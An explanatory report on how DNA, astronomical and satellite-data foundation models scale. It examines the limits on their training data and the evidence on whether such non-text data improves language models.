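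Wu and colleagues trained one version of GENERator on about 2 trillion bases of eukaryotic DNA and another on only the 386 billion in and around known genes. The version trained on all the DNA had lower loss but did worse on biological tasks, including some whose test sequences contained DNA from outside genes. Wu and colleagues think this is because repetitive stretches such as AAAAAA are easy to predict, which lowers the average loss, but carry little biological information. Loss is therefore a poor guide for comparing models trained on different datasets, though it is a reasonable one for models trained on the same DNA.

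They also measured how accurately GENERator and Evo 2 continue eukaryotic DNA. The table adds each model's training compute, estimated using C = 6ND and assuming both sizes of GENERator trained on the same number of tokens.

| Model | Approximate compute (FLOP) | Bases predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GENERator, 1 billion parameters | 2 × 10²¹ | 52% |
| Evo 2, 1 billion | 7 × 10²¹ | 50% |
| GENERator, 3 billion | 7 × 10²¹ | 56% |
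| Evo 2, 7 billion | 9 × 10²² | 60% |

Both model families improve with size. Evo 2 scored 4 percentage points higher than the larger GENERator, using roughly 13 times the compute. The test favors GENERator, which was trained only on eukaryotic DNA, while Evo 2 was also trained on DNA from bacteria and their viruses.

Elsewhere the gains from size are hard to see. Evo 2's larger version used 24 times the compute of the smaller one and ranked one place above it on ClinVar's coding variants. At predicting which genes bacteria can't live without, both versions only matched Evo 1, which used less than a hundredth of the larger version's compute. Most of Evo 2's extra training data came from eukaryotes, so this test shows only part of the effect of the extra compute. The Arc Institute has since released a 20-billion-parameter version that, according to the project's software page, *Evo 2*, performs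 as well as the 40-billion-parameter version at twice the speed.

Size has predicted performance even less well for the Nucleotide Transformer, a family of models that fill in hidden DNA. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a second-generation version with 500 million parameters had a higher average score than the original with 2.5 billion. The two versions differed in more than size, so the comparison doesn't show that adding parameters hurts performance, but better design clearly made up for a fivefold cut in parameters. *HGDNA* (2026) describes an even smaller model, with 30 million parameters and 19 billion training tokens. It averaged 71.8 on a standard set of genomic tests, 3.1 points above the 500-million-parameter Nucleotide Transformer. DNABERT-2, an older model with about 117 million parameters, still did better than the HGDNA model at finding where human regulatory proteins bind to DNA.

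### What happened to protein models

Protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids, reached a large scale before DNA models. The largest version of one such model, ESM3, has 98 billion parameters and took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to Brixi and colleagues. Researchers often test protein models on ProteinGym, a collection of laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins. Wu and colleagues say that performance on ProteinGym typically levels off as models grow and may get worse above about 10 billion parameters. They suspect that very large models fit statistical patterns unrelated to protein function.

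Ye and colleagues found something similar on ClinVar, where the older ESM-1b outperformed both ESM-2 and the public version of ESM3. *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026) cites research that attributes such irregular results to repetitive data and changes in the mix of sequences as datasets grow. Large datasets look more useful for other tasks. Munsamy and colleagues point to protein models that generated more varied, higher-quality sequences when developers added metagenomic data.

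### More DNA, or better-chosen DNA?

Munsamy and colleagues argue that a shortage of diverse sequence data is holding back biological AI. Most public genomes come from organisms that scientists can grow in a laboratory, and these genomes reveal little about how microbes and viruses interact in the wild. BaseData, which was meant to fill that gap, held more than 10 billion new genes from over a million new species at the time of training.

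Their best evidence comes from large serine recombinases, enzymes that insert long pieces of DNA into a genome at a specific site. They had the 28-billion-parameter model generate these enzymes at regular points during training and used software to estimate how reliably each would fold. The share with high scores rose steadily through all 9.7 trillion bases of training data, so the model was still improving when its data ran out.

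After further training on known pairs of enzymes and target sites, the model could design an enzyme from only 30 bases of a chosen site in the human genome. In laboratory tests, it produced working enzymes for every disease-related site tried, although the preprint gives the overall success rate as 63.2% in one place and 53.6% in another. The same base model also designed 33 short proteins to kill bacteria, and 32 worked. These results are impressive, but they don't isolate the value of more DNA. Munsamy and colleagues present a scaling trend for enzyme design, but their 1-billion-parameter model learned from 3,300 target sites, the 7-billion one from 340,000 and the 28-billion one from 4 million. Much of the improvement could come from the increase in model size, in general DNA or in specialized examples.

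The experiment with 350 billion bases from each source is a cleaner comparison because the amount of data was equal. The model trained on OpenGenome2's metagenomes did better at 100 million parameters, but the BaseData model did better at 7 billion. Munsamy and colleagues attribute the reversal to BaseData's longer unbroken pieces of DNA, which average 18,600 bases, compared with 4,000 in OpenGenome2's metagenomes. They think only the larger model can use the longer-range patterns in these pieces. If they are right, the gain came from better assembly of the same amount of DNA, and a developer could get some of that gain by resequencing existing samples with machines that produce longer reads.

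The evidence from other groups mostly favors careful selection as well. GENERator performed better when trained on a fifth of the available DNA than on all of it. Evo 2's developers got poor results from raw genomes and focused their training on genes. Satter and colleagues' pruning method cut most of the processing from DNA training with little loss of performance. They believe they were the first to study such pruning for DNA language models, so developers may still find easy ways to reduce processing.

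Choosing data well also means matching it to the task. METAGENE-1 averaged 93.0 on detecting pathogens in sewage, 5 points above the much smaller DNABERT-2. But it scored 82.3 on finding promoters, the DNA sequences where a cell starts reading a gene, while a Nucleotide Transformer with about a third as many parameters scored 88.1. Liu and colleagues attribute this weakness to their mixture of training data. A genomic language model can also do worse than a simple neural network with no pretraining. In scores that Liu and colleagues took from earlier research, such a network got 77.1 on the promoter task and HyenaDNA got 35.0.

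### Small models that compare species

The most direct challenge to large DNA models comes from an older method, aligning the genomes of many species so that matching positions sit in the same column. If nearly every mammal has the same letter in a column, changing it is probably harmful. A model like Evo 2 has to infer this from unaligned genomes and store what it learns in its parameters.

Ye and colleagues built GPN-Star, a language model that reads such an alignment together with the species' family tree. It has 200 million parameters and trained for several days on eight chips. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and trained for several months on more than 2,000 newer chips. GPN-Star was better than Evo 2 at identifying harmful protein-changing variants in ClinVar, as well as disease-causing variants outside genes. It was also better at identifying the variants most likely to influence traits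 such as those measured in UK Biobank. Evo 2 was of limited use for this task outside protein-coding DNA.

Training on more distant species didn't always help. Ye and colleagues trained separate versions of their model on vertebrates, mammals and primates. The vertebrate version was best for ClinVar's protein-changing variants, while the mammal version was best for harmful variants outside genes. This weakens the case for adding ever more distant species to a model intended for human medicine.

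They also say that large models that read one sequence at a time still do worse than much simpler statistical measures of conservation on some tasks. But Wu and colleagues found that GENERator and Evo 2 match or beat two of those measures, PhyloP and PhastCons, on ClinVar. The groups use different sets of variants, which may explain most of the disagreement. ClinVar is also an imperfect benchmark because, as Ye and colleagues point out, how common a variant is in the population helps determine its ClinVar label, and AlphaMissense was trained on that information.

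Evo 2 also did poorly in an independent test on a single gene. *Beyond the Black Box* examined variants in ACVRL1, a gene involved in an inherited blood vessel disorder. On 39 variants that several programs could score, the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.94 for AlphaMissense and 0.85 for CADD, a widely used tool that combines many kinds of evidence. Only 11 of the 39 variants were in the benign group, so the exact figures mean little, but the result shows how Evo 2 can perform when it has had no training on diagnoses or on the gene being tested.

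Defenders of large models reply that alignment-based methods need good alignments, and Wu and colleagues say that biologists lack enough related genomes to build them for many insects, plants and fungi. Ye and colleagues have trained GPN-Star for a fruit fly, a worm and a small flowering plant, but these are among the most studied species. Evo 2 can score DNA from an organism whose genome nobody has aligned with others, and it can write new sequences. Ye and colleagues accept that single-sequence models offer more flexibility and broader uses in exchange for the computing they require.

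Sequencing is still valuable when models use alignments, since each new species can improve them. But a laboratory with eight chips can benefit from that data, so the success of GPN-Star supports collecting more DNA but only weakly supports training enormous models on it.

### Has any DNA model run short of sequence?

None of the large models trained on public data has run out of DNA. Evo 2's developers discarded a third of the eukaryotic DNA they downloaded and trained the 40-billion-parameter version for about one pass over the dataset. Wu and colleagues set aside four fifths of their DNA and made six passes over the rest. *D3LM* (2026) offers a small-scale exception. It tested models of 50 to 500 million parameters at writing DNA and suggests that the larger model had learned all it could from its dataset and was fitting noise. Among the large models, EDEN came closest to running out,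 since it used everything in BaseData and was still improving when training ended, but its developers could have made a second pass or added public DNA.

A much larger model would face a shortage. Shah, Li and colleagues (2026), in *dnaHNet*, measured how much bacterial and archaeal DNA is compute-optimal for models of up to a billion parameters. With Evo 2's architecture and 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the best amount was 68 billion bases. By C = 6ND, that is about 350 bases per parameter, compared with 20 tokens per parameter for text. If the best amount grows with the square root of compute, as it does for text, then

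D = 68 billion × √(C / (8 × 10¹⁹))

| Training compute (FLOP) | Bases needed |
|---|---|
| 2.25 × 10²⁴ (Evo 2) | 11 trillion |
| 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 40 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 170 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁸ (a run that would exhaust public text) | 1,700 trillion |

The formula gives 11 trillion bases for Evo 2, close to the 9.3 trillion that its developers used. At about 12 times Evo 2's compute, a model would need 40 trillion, which is the high estimate for all the distinct DNA in the public archives. These estimates extrapolate a very long way from results on small models, and a different architecture would change them. Shah and colleagues' own design, which learns to group bases into longer units, did best with 140 billion bases at the same compute, about twice as many. Repeating the data would help, but nobody has measured how much it helps for DNA as carefully as Muennighoff and colleagues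 did for text.

Basecamp Research already speaks of an evolutionary "data wall". In March 2026, it claimed that BaseData was more than ten times larger than all public resources combined. That comparison seems to count only catalogued sequences, since the Logan project found 109 billion protein sequences in public raw data. In June, Basecamp Research said it aimed to make BaseData 100 times larger within two years, with partners including Anthropic and NVIDIA. If the number of bases grew by the same factor, the collection would reach 970 trillion bases. That would be more than enough for a DNA model with Grok 4's compute, if most of the new sequence differed from what the company already had.

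## What happens when models are scaled up on astronomical data?

Models trained on telescope data are far smaller than the largest DNA models. Their developers hoped they would improve steadily with more data and parameters, as language models have, and some argued that observations of the Earth and sky could supply almost unlimited tokens. Larger models have since performed somewhat better, but on many tasks the gains stop early as model size increases.

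### Turning a galaxy into tokens

*AstroPT* (Smith, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) trains a model of the same name on three-color images of galaxies, each 512 pixels on a side. It cuts each image into a 32 by 32 grid of patches, which gives 1,024 tokens. Each patch is 16 by 16 pixels, or 768 numbers (256 pixels in three colors). A small network converts these numbers into the same kind of internal vector that a language model uses for a piece of a word. The patches enter the model in a spiral around the galaxy's center, and the model learns to predict each one from those before it.

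A language model picks the next token from a fixed list, but no list of all possible patches exists, so AstroPT outputs 768 numbers instead. Its loss measures how far those numbers are from the real ones, which means it can't be compared directly with a text model's loss.

A newer model, AION-1, does use a fixed list. Parker, Lanusse and colleagues (2025, *AION-1*) first trained a separate network to compress a 96-by-96-pixel image into a 24-by-24 grid of codes, so each of the 576 tokens covers 4 by 4 pixels. AstroPT would divide the same image into 36 tokens, a sixteenth as many. Astronomy has no natural equivalent of words to guide the choice of token size (Zhao and Ting, 2026, *Foundation Models for Astrophysics*).

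Other observations are converted into tokens differently. A spectrum shows how much light an object gives off at each wavelength, and AION-1 compresses one with 8,704 wavelengths into 273 tokens. It sorts single numbers, such as a galaxy's total brightness, into 1,024 bins, so that each number becomes one token. A light curve is a series of brightness measurements over time, and each measurement can be a token. Because telescopes observe at irregular intervals, models also receive the time of each measurement, along with its uncertainty.

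### The claim that data would not be a limit

The boldest estimate of how many tokens observations could supply came from satellite measurements of the Earth, not astronomy. In *EarthPT*, Smith, Fleming and Geach (2023) trained a model to forecast how land would look from above in the coming months. Each token recorded the brightness of one 10-meter square of ground on one date, in ten bands of visible and infrared light. The largest version had 700 million parameters and was trained on 14 billion tokens from a single 100-kilometer square in Britain.

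They estimated that about 10¹⁵ tokens, or 1,000 trillion, were available worldwide. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 50 trillion parameters, so they wrote that they were "not currently data constrained". The training square, which covers 10,000 square kilometers, yielded about 100 billion tokens over eight years. The world's land area is roughly 15,000 times as large, which gives a similar total of about 1,500 trillion.

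But 1,000 trillion tokens is only 2.5 times the effective stock of public text. Even if every satellite token were as useful as a text token, adding them all would sustain 2.4-fold annual growth for only another 1.4 years. The 1,000 trillion figure also depends on treating every pixel as a token. If each token were a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, the same measurements would make about 4 trillion tokens.

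A model would learn very little from many of those tokens. Neighboring squares in a wheat field look alike and change in much the same way each year. EarthPT had a median error of 0.05 when forecasting a vegetation index that ranges from −1 to 1. Averaging the pattern of the previous seven years gave an error of 0.08, so a method with no learning already captured most of what there was to predict.

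Clouds often hide the ground from satellite cameras, so EarthPT was trained on images from ClearSky, a proprietary program that uses radar to predict what a camera would have seen. A larger EarthPT would therefore use some of its capacity to learn another model's predictions.

Finally, the estimate assumes that the Chinchilla law holds for satellite data. Smith and colleagues called the law a convenient rule of thumb and warned that it might not suit such data. Their evidence for further scaling was that their larger models were still improving when training ended.

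The AstroPT paper extended the argument to astronomical data. It estimated that the Rubin Observatory would record more than 12 billion patches a night, and suggested that training on observations alongside text would help to solve the "token crisis". But Rubin photographs the same sky repeatedly, so its ten-year survey will contain at most about 0.3 trillion distinct patches. AstroPT itself was not trained on text, and *What AstroPT knows about galaxies* (Duraphe, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which Smith co-wrote, states that it does not claim that astronomical data helps to train language models.

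### Where AstroPT stopped improving

Smith and colleagues trained eight versions of AstroPT, with 1 million to 2.1 billion parameters, on about 8.5 million galaxy images, or 8.7 billion tokens. The loss fell steadily as the models grew to 89 million parameters and then leveled off. Llama 3.1-405B has about 4,500 times as many parameters as the 89-million-parameter model.

To find out what the models had learned, the team froze each one and fitted a linear formula to predict nine properties of a galaxy from the model's internal representation of it. These included its brightness in two colors, its total stellar mass, how fast it forms new stars, and features that volunteers had judged by eye, such as whether it has tightly wound spiral arms. Accuracy rose with model size for all nine properties, and it jumped at 12 million parameters for total stellar mass and tight spiral arms.

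But the team ran these tests only on models of up to 89 million parameters. The experiment therefore shows where the loss stopped improving, but not whether larger models, such as the 2.1-billion-parameter version, would have done better on any of the nine properties.

### Possible reasons for the plateau

Smith and colleagues suspected that the loss leveled off because the images contained too little information. There seem to have been enough images. At 20 tokens per parameter, 8.7 billion tokens would be enough for a model of about 430 million parameters, five times the size at which the loss leveled off, although the best ratio could be different for galaxies.

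Most of each image is empty sky, and AstroPT rescales every patch to the same average and spread. This magnifies the faint, unpredictable noise in an empty patch until it is as strong as the structure in a bright one. Hemmati, Helou and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *JAISP* by giving more weight to pixels with light from stars and galaxies, because otherwise a model could lower its loss by reproducing blank sky while drawing the galaxies badly.

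AstroPT's developers later retrained it on images cropped so that the galaxy fills most of the frame. UniverseTBD's model page, *astroPTv2.0*, reports "promising scaling" for versions of up to 850 million parameters. This suggests that empty sky caused at least part of the plateau. The original images were also JPEGs, which discard fine detail, and Smith and colleagues proposed trying less processed images or spectra.

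AstroPT's patches may also have been too coarse. Each one is about 4 arcseconds wide, enough to contain a small galaxy. Hemmati and colleagues tested finer tokens in their own model and found that halving the spacing from 0.4 to 0.2 arcseconds barely changed how well the model reconstructed images. But both spacings are much finer than AstroPT's, so the result doesn't show whether AstroPT would have gained from smaller patches.

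Models can also keep improving on useful tasks after their loss plateaus. In *TESSERA v2*, Ball, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained 395 models on satellite measurements of the Earth and tested each on 15 tasks, such as classifying land and detecting changes. The correlation between loss and average score was only −0.18, where −1 would mean that scores always rose in proportion to the fall in loss. Developers who chose models by their loss would have needed 2 to 5 times as much compute to reach the same score. These models learned by matching two partial records of the same place, whereas AstroPT learns by predicting patches, so the correlation could be stronger for AstroPT.

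Some tasks are also too easy to show the benefits of a larger model. Duraphe and colleagues examined AstroPT models with 1, 21 and 100 million parameters and found that a galaxy's apparent brightness could be read from them early in training. Its redshift, the stretching of its light that indicates distance, became readable later. Its rate of star formation relative to its mass was still hard to read after a full pass through the data. *Scaling Laws for Galaxy Images* (2024) reports a similar split for models trained on 840,000 images labeled by volunteers. More labeled images improved performance on every task, but more parameters helped only with some, typically those where human judgments are more subjective.

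### AION-1 against specialized models

AstroPT learned from one kind of image. AION-1 combines images, spectra and other measurements, 39 kinds of data in all. They come from the Multimodal Universe, a collection of about 100 terabytes of astronomical data that Angeloudi, Audenaert and colleagues (2024) prepared for machine learning. AION-1 uses five surveys from the collection, with over 200 million observations of stars, galaxies and quasars. During training, it predicts some of an object's tokens from others, so it can learn, for example, what a galaxy's image implies about its spectrum.

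The astronomical data amounts to less than 1% of the number of tokens Llama 3 trained on. The largest survey has 122 million galaxy images, which make 70 billion tokens at 576 tokens per image, and everything else adds perhaps 10 to 30 billion. AION-1 also reused its data, training on about 1.7 billion examples, or eight for every observation.

Parker and colleagues trained versions with 300 million, 800 million and 3.1 billion parameters. For most tasks, they then froze each version and trained only a small network on top of it. The table compares the results with the best specialized or earlier model they tested. Higher is better in every row, and 1 or 100% is perfect.

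| Task | 300 million | 800 million | 3.1 billion | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a galaxy's redshift from images and brightness | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 (images only) |
| Classifying a galaxy's shape | 84.0% | 87.2% | 86.5% | 89.6% |
| Estimating a star's iron content from its spectrum | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Outlining spiral arms | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Finding merging galaxies | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

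AION-1 is competitive with specialized models but doesn't consistently beat them. The redshift comparison favors it, because it received brightness measurements that the other model did not. On galaxy shapes it lost to Zoobot, a model trained on volunteers' labels, which *Opportunities in AI/ML for the Rubin LSST Dark Energy Science Collaboration* (2026) describes as arguably the first foundation model for images in optical astronomy. (A foundation model is one that developers train once on broad data and then reuse for many tasks.)

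AION-1's advantage is clearest when labels are scarce. With 100 to 1,000 labeled examples, it classified at least 80% of galaxy shapes correctly, while a conventional model trained from scratch stayed below 70%. A classifier built on AION-1 for one telescope's images also worked about equally well on another's without further training. These abilities are useful because astronomers often have a few hundred confirmed examples of a rare object and millions of unlabeled images.

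Model size mattered much less. A tenfold increase in parameters barely changed most scores, and the largest version was slightly worse than the smallest at measuring iron in stars. The main exception was finding mergers. Adding a different kind of data did not always help either. When the team added Gaia telescope data on stars to the training mixture, the loss on galaxies went up.

### Newer studies of satellite and telescope data

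The best evidence for continued scaling still comes from satellites that observe the Earth. Ball and colleagues used their 395 small models to estimate how to divide more compute between model size and data. By their fit, ten times the compute should go to a model 2.3 times as large, trained on 4.3 times as much data, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' rule for text increases both about 3.2-fold. They then trained models with 0.5, 1 and 2 billion parameters. The average score rose from 0.572 for the smallest to 0.608 for the largest, in line with the prediction.

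The 2-billion-parameter model trained on 14 billion series, each covering one 10-meter square for one year. The world's land would supply about 13 trillion such series for 2017 to 2025, so the model used roughly 0.1% of them. EarthPT's claim that data is not the limit holds for models of this size. Cost matters more, because few users could afford to run 2 billion parameters over the whole planet. Ball and colleagues therefore trained a 44-million-parameter model to imitate the large one, and the smaller model outscored every rival product they tested.

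Work on Rubin and Euclid data is at a much earlier stage. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)* (2025) applied AstroPT to Euclid's first observations. Hemmati and colleagues' model, JAISP, combines images from both telescopes and has only 9.1 million parameters. Its training data consisted of 790 overlapping tiles covering about as much sky as the full Moon. By learning to predict each of ten color bands from the other nine, it helped detect objects about a quarter fainter than Euclid's sharpest camera could reveal alone. It also reduced typical mismatches in position between bands from 50 milliarcseconds to 6–10, and it worked just as well on another part of the sky. A small model trained on little data can therefore be very useful when it is designed around a particular measurement.

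Astronomers may not need to train a large model. In *Gestalt*, Smith and Sourav (2026) fed galaxy images to 22 existing models and merged their internal representations with a simple statistical method. The combination beat all 22 models on 19 of 21 measures, without any new large-scale training. Smith had also led the AstroPT and EarthPT papers, which looked to much larger models trained on observations.

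### How far these models are from the frontier

The training compute figures in the table are estimates based on each model's size and the length of its training, and they are rough for the models trained on observations.

| Model | Parameters | Training data | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EarthPT | 700 million | 14 billion tokens | 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| AstroPT, largest version | 2.1 billion | 8.7 billion tokens per pass | 1 × 10²⁰ per pass |
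| AION-1, largest version | 3.1 billion | About 640 billion tokens, including repeats | 6 × 10²¹ |
| TESSERA v2, largest version | 2 billion | 14 billion one-year series | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | Not published | Not published | About 5 × 10²⁶ |

Grok 4 used about 80,000 times as much compute as AION-1. Nobody has tested what a model of that size would learn from astronomical data, and results from models as small as AION-1 can't rule out surprises.

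Some much larger "astronomy models" are language models trained on papers. *AstroMLab 2* (2024) describes versions of Meta's Llama models, with up to 70 billion parameters, that were further trained on the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of astronomy papers. The extra training took about 2,000 GPU-hours for the largest models. *AstroMLab 4* (2025) presents a later 70-billion-parameter model for answering astronomy questions. These models show that a little specialized text can adapt a language model to a subject. Their training data is part of the text supply, so they provide no evidence about the value of telescope measurements.

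### What holds astronomical models back?

Astronomers disagree about the importance of data. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) notes that researchers have found predictable improvements with scale for images, spectra and light curves. But Zhao and Ting call scale "a weaker lever in astronomy than in language", partly because telescopes can make only a limited number of observations. Simulations can produce more data, but realistic ones take a lot of computing power and never match real observations exactly.

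Raw data does not seem to be the main obstacle at today's model sizes. At 20 tokens per parameter, AION-1's largest version would need 62 billion tokens, and it had more than that. A model ten times larger would need 620 billion. Rubin's distinct patches would yield up to about 5 trillion tokens if developers divided them as finely as AION-1 does, although the observatory will take years to collect the data.

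Money and access are more immediate problems. *The "Rubin 2036: Opportunities for Discovery" Workshop* (2026), a roadmap for the observatory's future, says that training a model on Rubin's own images would require infrastructure, not telescope time: steady access to GPUs, permission to download images in bulk, and reliable labels for testing. The project would take two to three years to set up. But compute alone doesn't explain why the models are so small. AION-1's largest version trained for about 24,000 GPU-hours, which would cost around $73,000 at $3 an hour, and a well-funded research group could afford several times that.

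The stronger obstacle is that larger models have not yet proved useful enough to justify the expense. Zhao and Ting report that where labels are plentiful, pretrained models often fail to beat models trained directly for the task. Where labels are scarce, pretraining helps, but the shortage makes it hard to measure whether a bigger model is better. Many of the available labels are estimates from fitting a physical model to the data, so a network can score well by reproducing that model's errors. Better labels, especially for difficult properties and rare objects, would let astronomers test whether the plateau is real, and would probably do more for astronomy now than another tenfold increase in parameters.

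## Does training on DNA or sky data improve a language model?

Evo 2 and AION-1 learned from measurements alone, so their results can't show whether the same data would improve a model that reads and writes English. That depends on transfer, which is improvement on one kind of data or task from training on another. Researchers have measured transfer between languages in detail. For example, *ATLAS* (2025) estimated how much 38 languages help or hinder a model in learning the others. Most published measurements of transfer from non-text data to text involve images, sound or artificial patterns, so they are the closest evidence on whether DNA or galaxy data would help.

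The size of the effect can be expressed as an exchange rate, the number of text tokens that one token of another kind is worth to a language model. Suppose that training on 100 billion tokens of text and 10 billion of DNA gives the same loss on text as training on 101 billion tokens of text. The DNA then has an exchange rate of 0.1. With T text tokens, S scientific tokens and an exchange rate w, the model has the equivalent of

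T + wS

tokens of text. If w is zero, the scientific data does nothing for the model's English. If w is negative, it makes the model's English worse.

The answer also depends on whether the scientific data is added to the text or replaces some of it. Some experiments add other data to a fixed amount of text, which also increases training compute. Others keep compute fixed, so each token of other data replaces a token of new or repeated text. Data that helps in the first kind of experiment can hurt in the second.

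### From English to Python

The first careful measurements came from OpenAI. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained models on 24 billion characters of ordinary text and then on various amounts of Python code. They compared each one with a model of the same size trained only on Python, and calculated how much more Python the second model would have needed to reach the same loss on code. They called this amount the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that it followed a simple law:

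D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python in the second stage, and N is the number of parameters. For transfer from text to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

For a model with 100 million parameters and 1 million characters of Python, the law gives a D_T of about 250 million characters, so training on text first helped as much as adding 250 times the Python available. With 10 million characters of Python, D_T rises to only 380 million, or 38 times the Python available. Transfer is therefore most valuable when the data a developer wants is scarce.

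The transfer looks much smaller when measured against the amount of text that produced it. It took 24 billion characters of text to replace 250 million characters of Python, so each character of text replaced about 0.01 characters of Python. English and Python have a lot in common, including comments and variable names written in English. When half of the first stage was other programming languages, the benefit to a model that had seen no Python was about ten times larger, so similarity between the two kinds of data matters a great deal.

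Hernandez and colleagues also found that pretraining on text hurt their smallest models, which had about a million parameters, when the models were then trained on more than about 100 million characters of Python. They called this ossification, and compared pretraining to a bad starting point from which the model has trouble recovering. They thought that better tuning might fix the problem and that large models might not have it.

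This law is unfavorable to a frontier developer who adds DNA to improve a model's English, because English text is already plentiful. The law was fitted to cases with at most a tenth of the data needed to get within 1% of the best possible loss for a model of that size. By Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants, a run with 400 trillion tokens of text would already be within 1%, which is outside the range of those cases.

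A later study suggests that a large amount of DNA may not make up for its being so different from English. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fitted the law

L = (A × p^(−α) + G) × f^(−β) + E

where p is the number of pretraining steps, f is the amount of data in the second stage, and G is the "transfer gap" between the two kinds of data. More pretraining shrinks the first term but leaves G unchanged. If G is large for DNA and English, a model could train on DNA forever and still have nearly everything to learn about English.

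### Mixing several kinds of data

Modern developers usually mix different kinds of data in one run instead of training on them in sequence. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, did this with text, code, speech, images, captioned images, transcribed speech and molecules written as strings of symbols. They ran more than 250 experiments, with models of 8 million to 30 billion parameters. For two kinds of data, i and j, in equal amounts, they proposed

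L(N, Dᵢ, Dⱼ) = ½[L(N, Dᵢ) + L(N, Dⱼ)] − C + A/N^α + B/(Dᵢ + Dⱼ)^β

The first part is the average loss of two separate models, each trained on one kind of data. C is the most that combining the two kinds can reduce that loss. The last two terms represent competition between them for the model's limited capacity and training, and they shrink as the model and dataset grow. Training one model on the mixture gives a lower loss than the average of the separate models when C is larger than the sum of the last two terms.

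For speech and text, the law predicted that this would happen at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. A model with 30 billion parameters, trained on slightly more than 45 billion tokens, beat the separate models. This is the best evidence that a mixture that hurts a small model can help a large one, so small experiments may underestimate the value of scientific data.

However, it is weak evidence that DNA helps, partly because speech is itself language. The law also averages the loss over both kinds of data, so a mixture can count as a success even if the model improves only on speech. The only scientific data the researchers tested was molecules, which they paired with code rather than ordinary text.

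Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, measured each direction separately. They ran 268 experiments with mixture-of-experts models of up to 8.3 billion parameters, trained on text, images and audio. If the text isn't repeated and there is one other kind of data, their law for the effective amount of text is

D_eff = D × e^(v × h)

where D is the number of text tokens, h is the other data's share of the mixture and v is the strength of the transfer. For images, v was −0.558. With 1 trillion tokens of text and 100 billion of images, h is 0.091, and the model learns about as much as it would from 950 billion tokens of text. The images therefore have an exchange rate of about −0.5. They also take up capacity, which in this example leaves the model about 4% fewer parameters to use for text.

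For audio, v was slightly positive at 0.146, but Khandelwal and colleagues treat it as zero because the estimate changed so much when they left out one model size at a time. They warn that their coefficients depend on the tokenizers, the architecture and data quality.

Studies with other designs found less harm. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) reports that adding as much visual data as text barely affected a model's performance on text, which puts the exchange rate of visual data near zero. It also reports that adding text made the model better at generating images.

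*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), from Meta and Oxford, shows that the effect of adding images to the training data depends on the kind of image. Each model trained on 50 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of one type of image, except for a comparison model that trained on the text alone.

| Images added | Change in perplexity on text |
|---|---|
| Plain backgrounds of a single color | −0.211 |
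| Random noise | −0.183 |
| Instructional videos | +0.052 |
| Photographs | +0.075 |

Lower is better, so the blank and noisy pictures helped slightly and the realistic ones hurt slightly. The researchers say this is because complex images compete with text for the model's capacity, while simple ones don't. They used only one random seed, so some of these small differences could be due to chance.

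Much of a telescope image is dark background and noise, so training on telescope images could conceivably help a little too. But the benefit can't come from anything the model learned about the world, since a blue rectangle contains no information about it. A developer who wanted this effect could generate blank images at almost no cost instead of using telescope data.

Studies of mixtures are also hard to compare. According to *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026), several added text to a collection of captioned images, which changed both the share of paired data and the total amount of data, so their results can't separate the two effects. The difference matters for scientific archives because most DNA fragments and patches of sky have no text description.

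### Training on patterns before words

Any richly structured data may teach a model general skills, such as keeping track of nested parts or copying from earlier in a sequence. In 2020, Isabel Papadimitriou and Dan Jurafsky of Stanford trained small neural networks on music, computer code or nested parentheses, then let them adjust only their representations of words before testing how well they predicted Spanish. These networks did better than networks trained on random sequences.

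Researchers have since applied the idea to modern language models by training them briefly on artificial data before ordinary pretraining, a stage they call pre-pretraining. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) used formal languages, which are artificial languages with strict rules. In one, for example, every opening bracket needs a matching closing bracket. A model with a billion parameters trained this way needed 33% fewer tokens in total to reach the same loss on text as a model trained only on about 1.6 billion tokens of text.

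*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) reported larger gains from patterns on a grid. Each grid has 12 by 12 cells, each holding one of ten values. A small neural network with random parameters takes a cell and its eight neighbors as input and sets the cell's next value. Repeating this produces a series of grids. The researchers cut the grids into patches of four cells and turned them into tokens. Every series follows a different random rule, so a language model can predict the next grid only by inferring the rule from the earlier ones.

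Models with up to 3 billion parameters were first trained on 164 million of these tokens, then on text, mathematics or code. In the main experiments, their final perplexity was 4 to 6% lower than that of models that skipped the first stage. The patterns also worked better than a first stage with ten times as many tokens of web text. Gains on reasoning tests were smaller. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share solved in at least one of 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

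The largest model trained on 98 billion tokens of text. With the patterns, it reached the ordinary model's final loss after about 61 billion, a 1.6-fold saving. The 164 million tokens of patterns therefore replaced about 37 billion tokens of text, or about 225 text tokens per pattern token. This ratio can't be applied to larger amounts of patterns, because they work as a warm-up, and the benefit doesn't grow in proportion to the warm-up's length. If the 1.6-fold saving held for frontier models, it would provide a one-time delay of about six months before a text shortage.

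Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, give strong reasons to doubt that it would hold. They repeated one of the grid experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and 9 billion tokens of text, and found a 5.4% improvement. They then made one change, drawing the model's initial random token representations from a much narrower range. With this change, the model trained only on text improved by 9.0%, and the patterns no longer gave any advantage.

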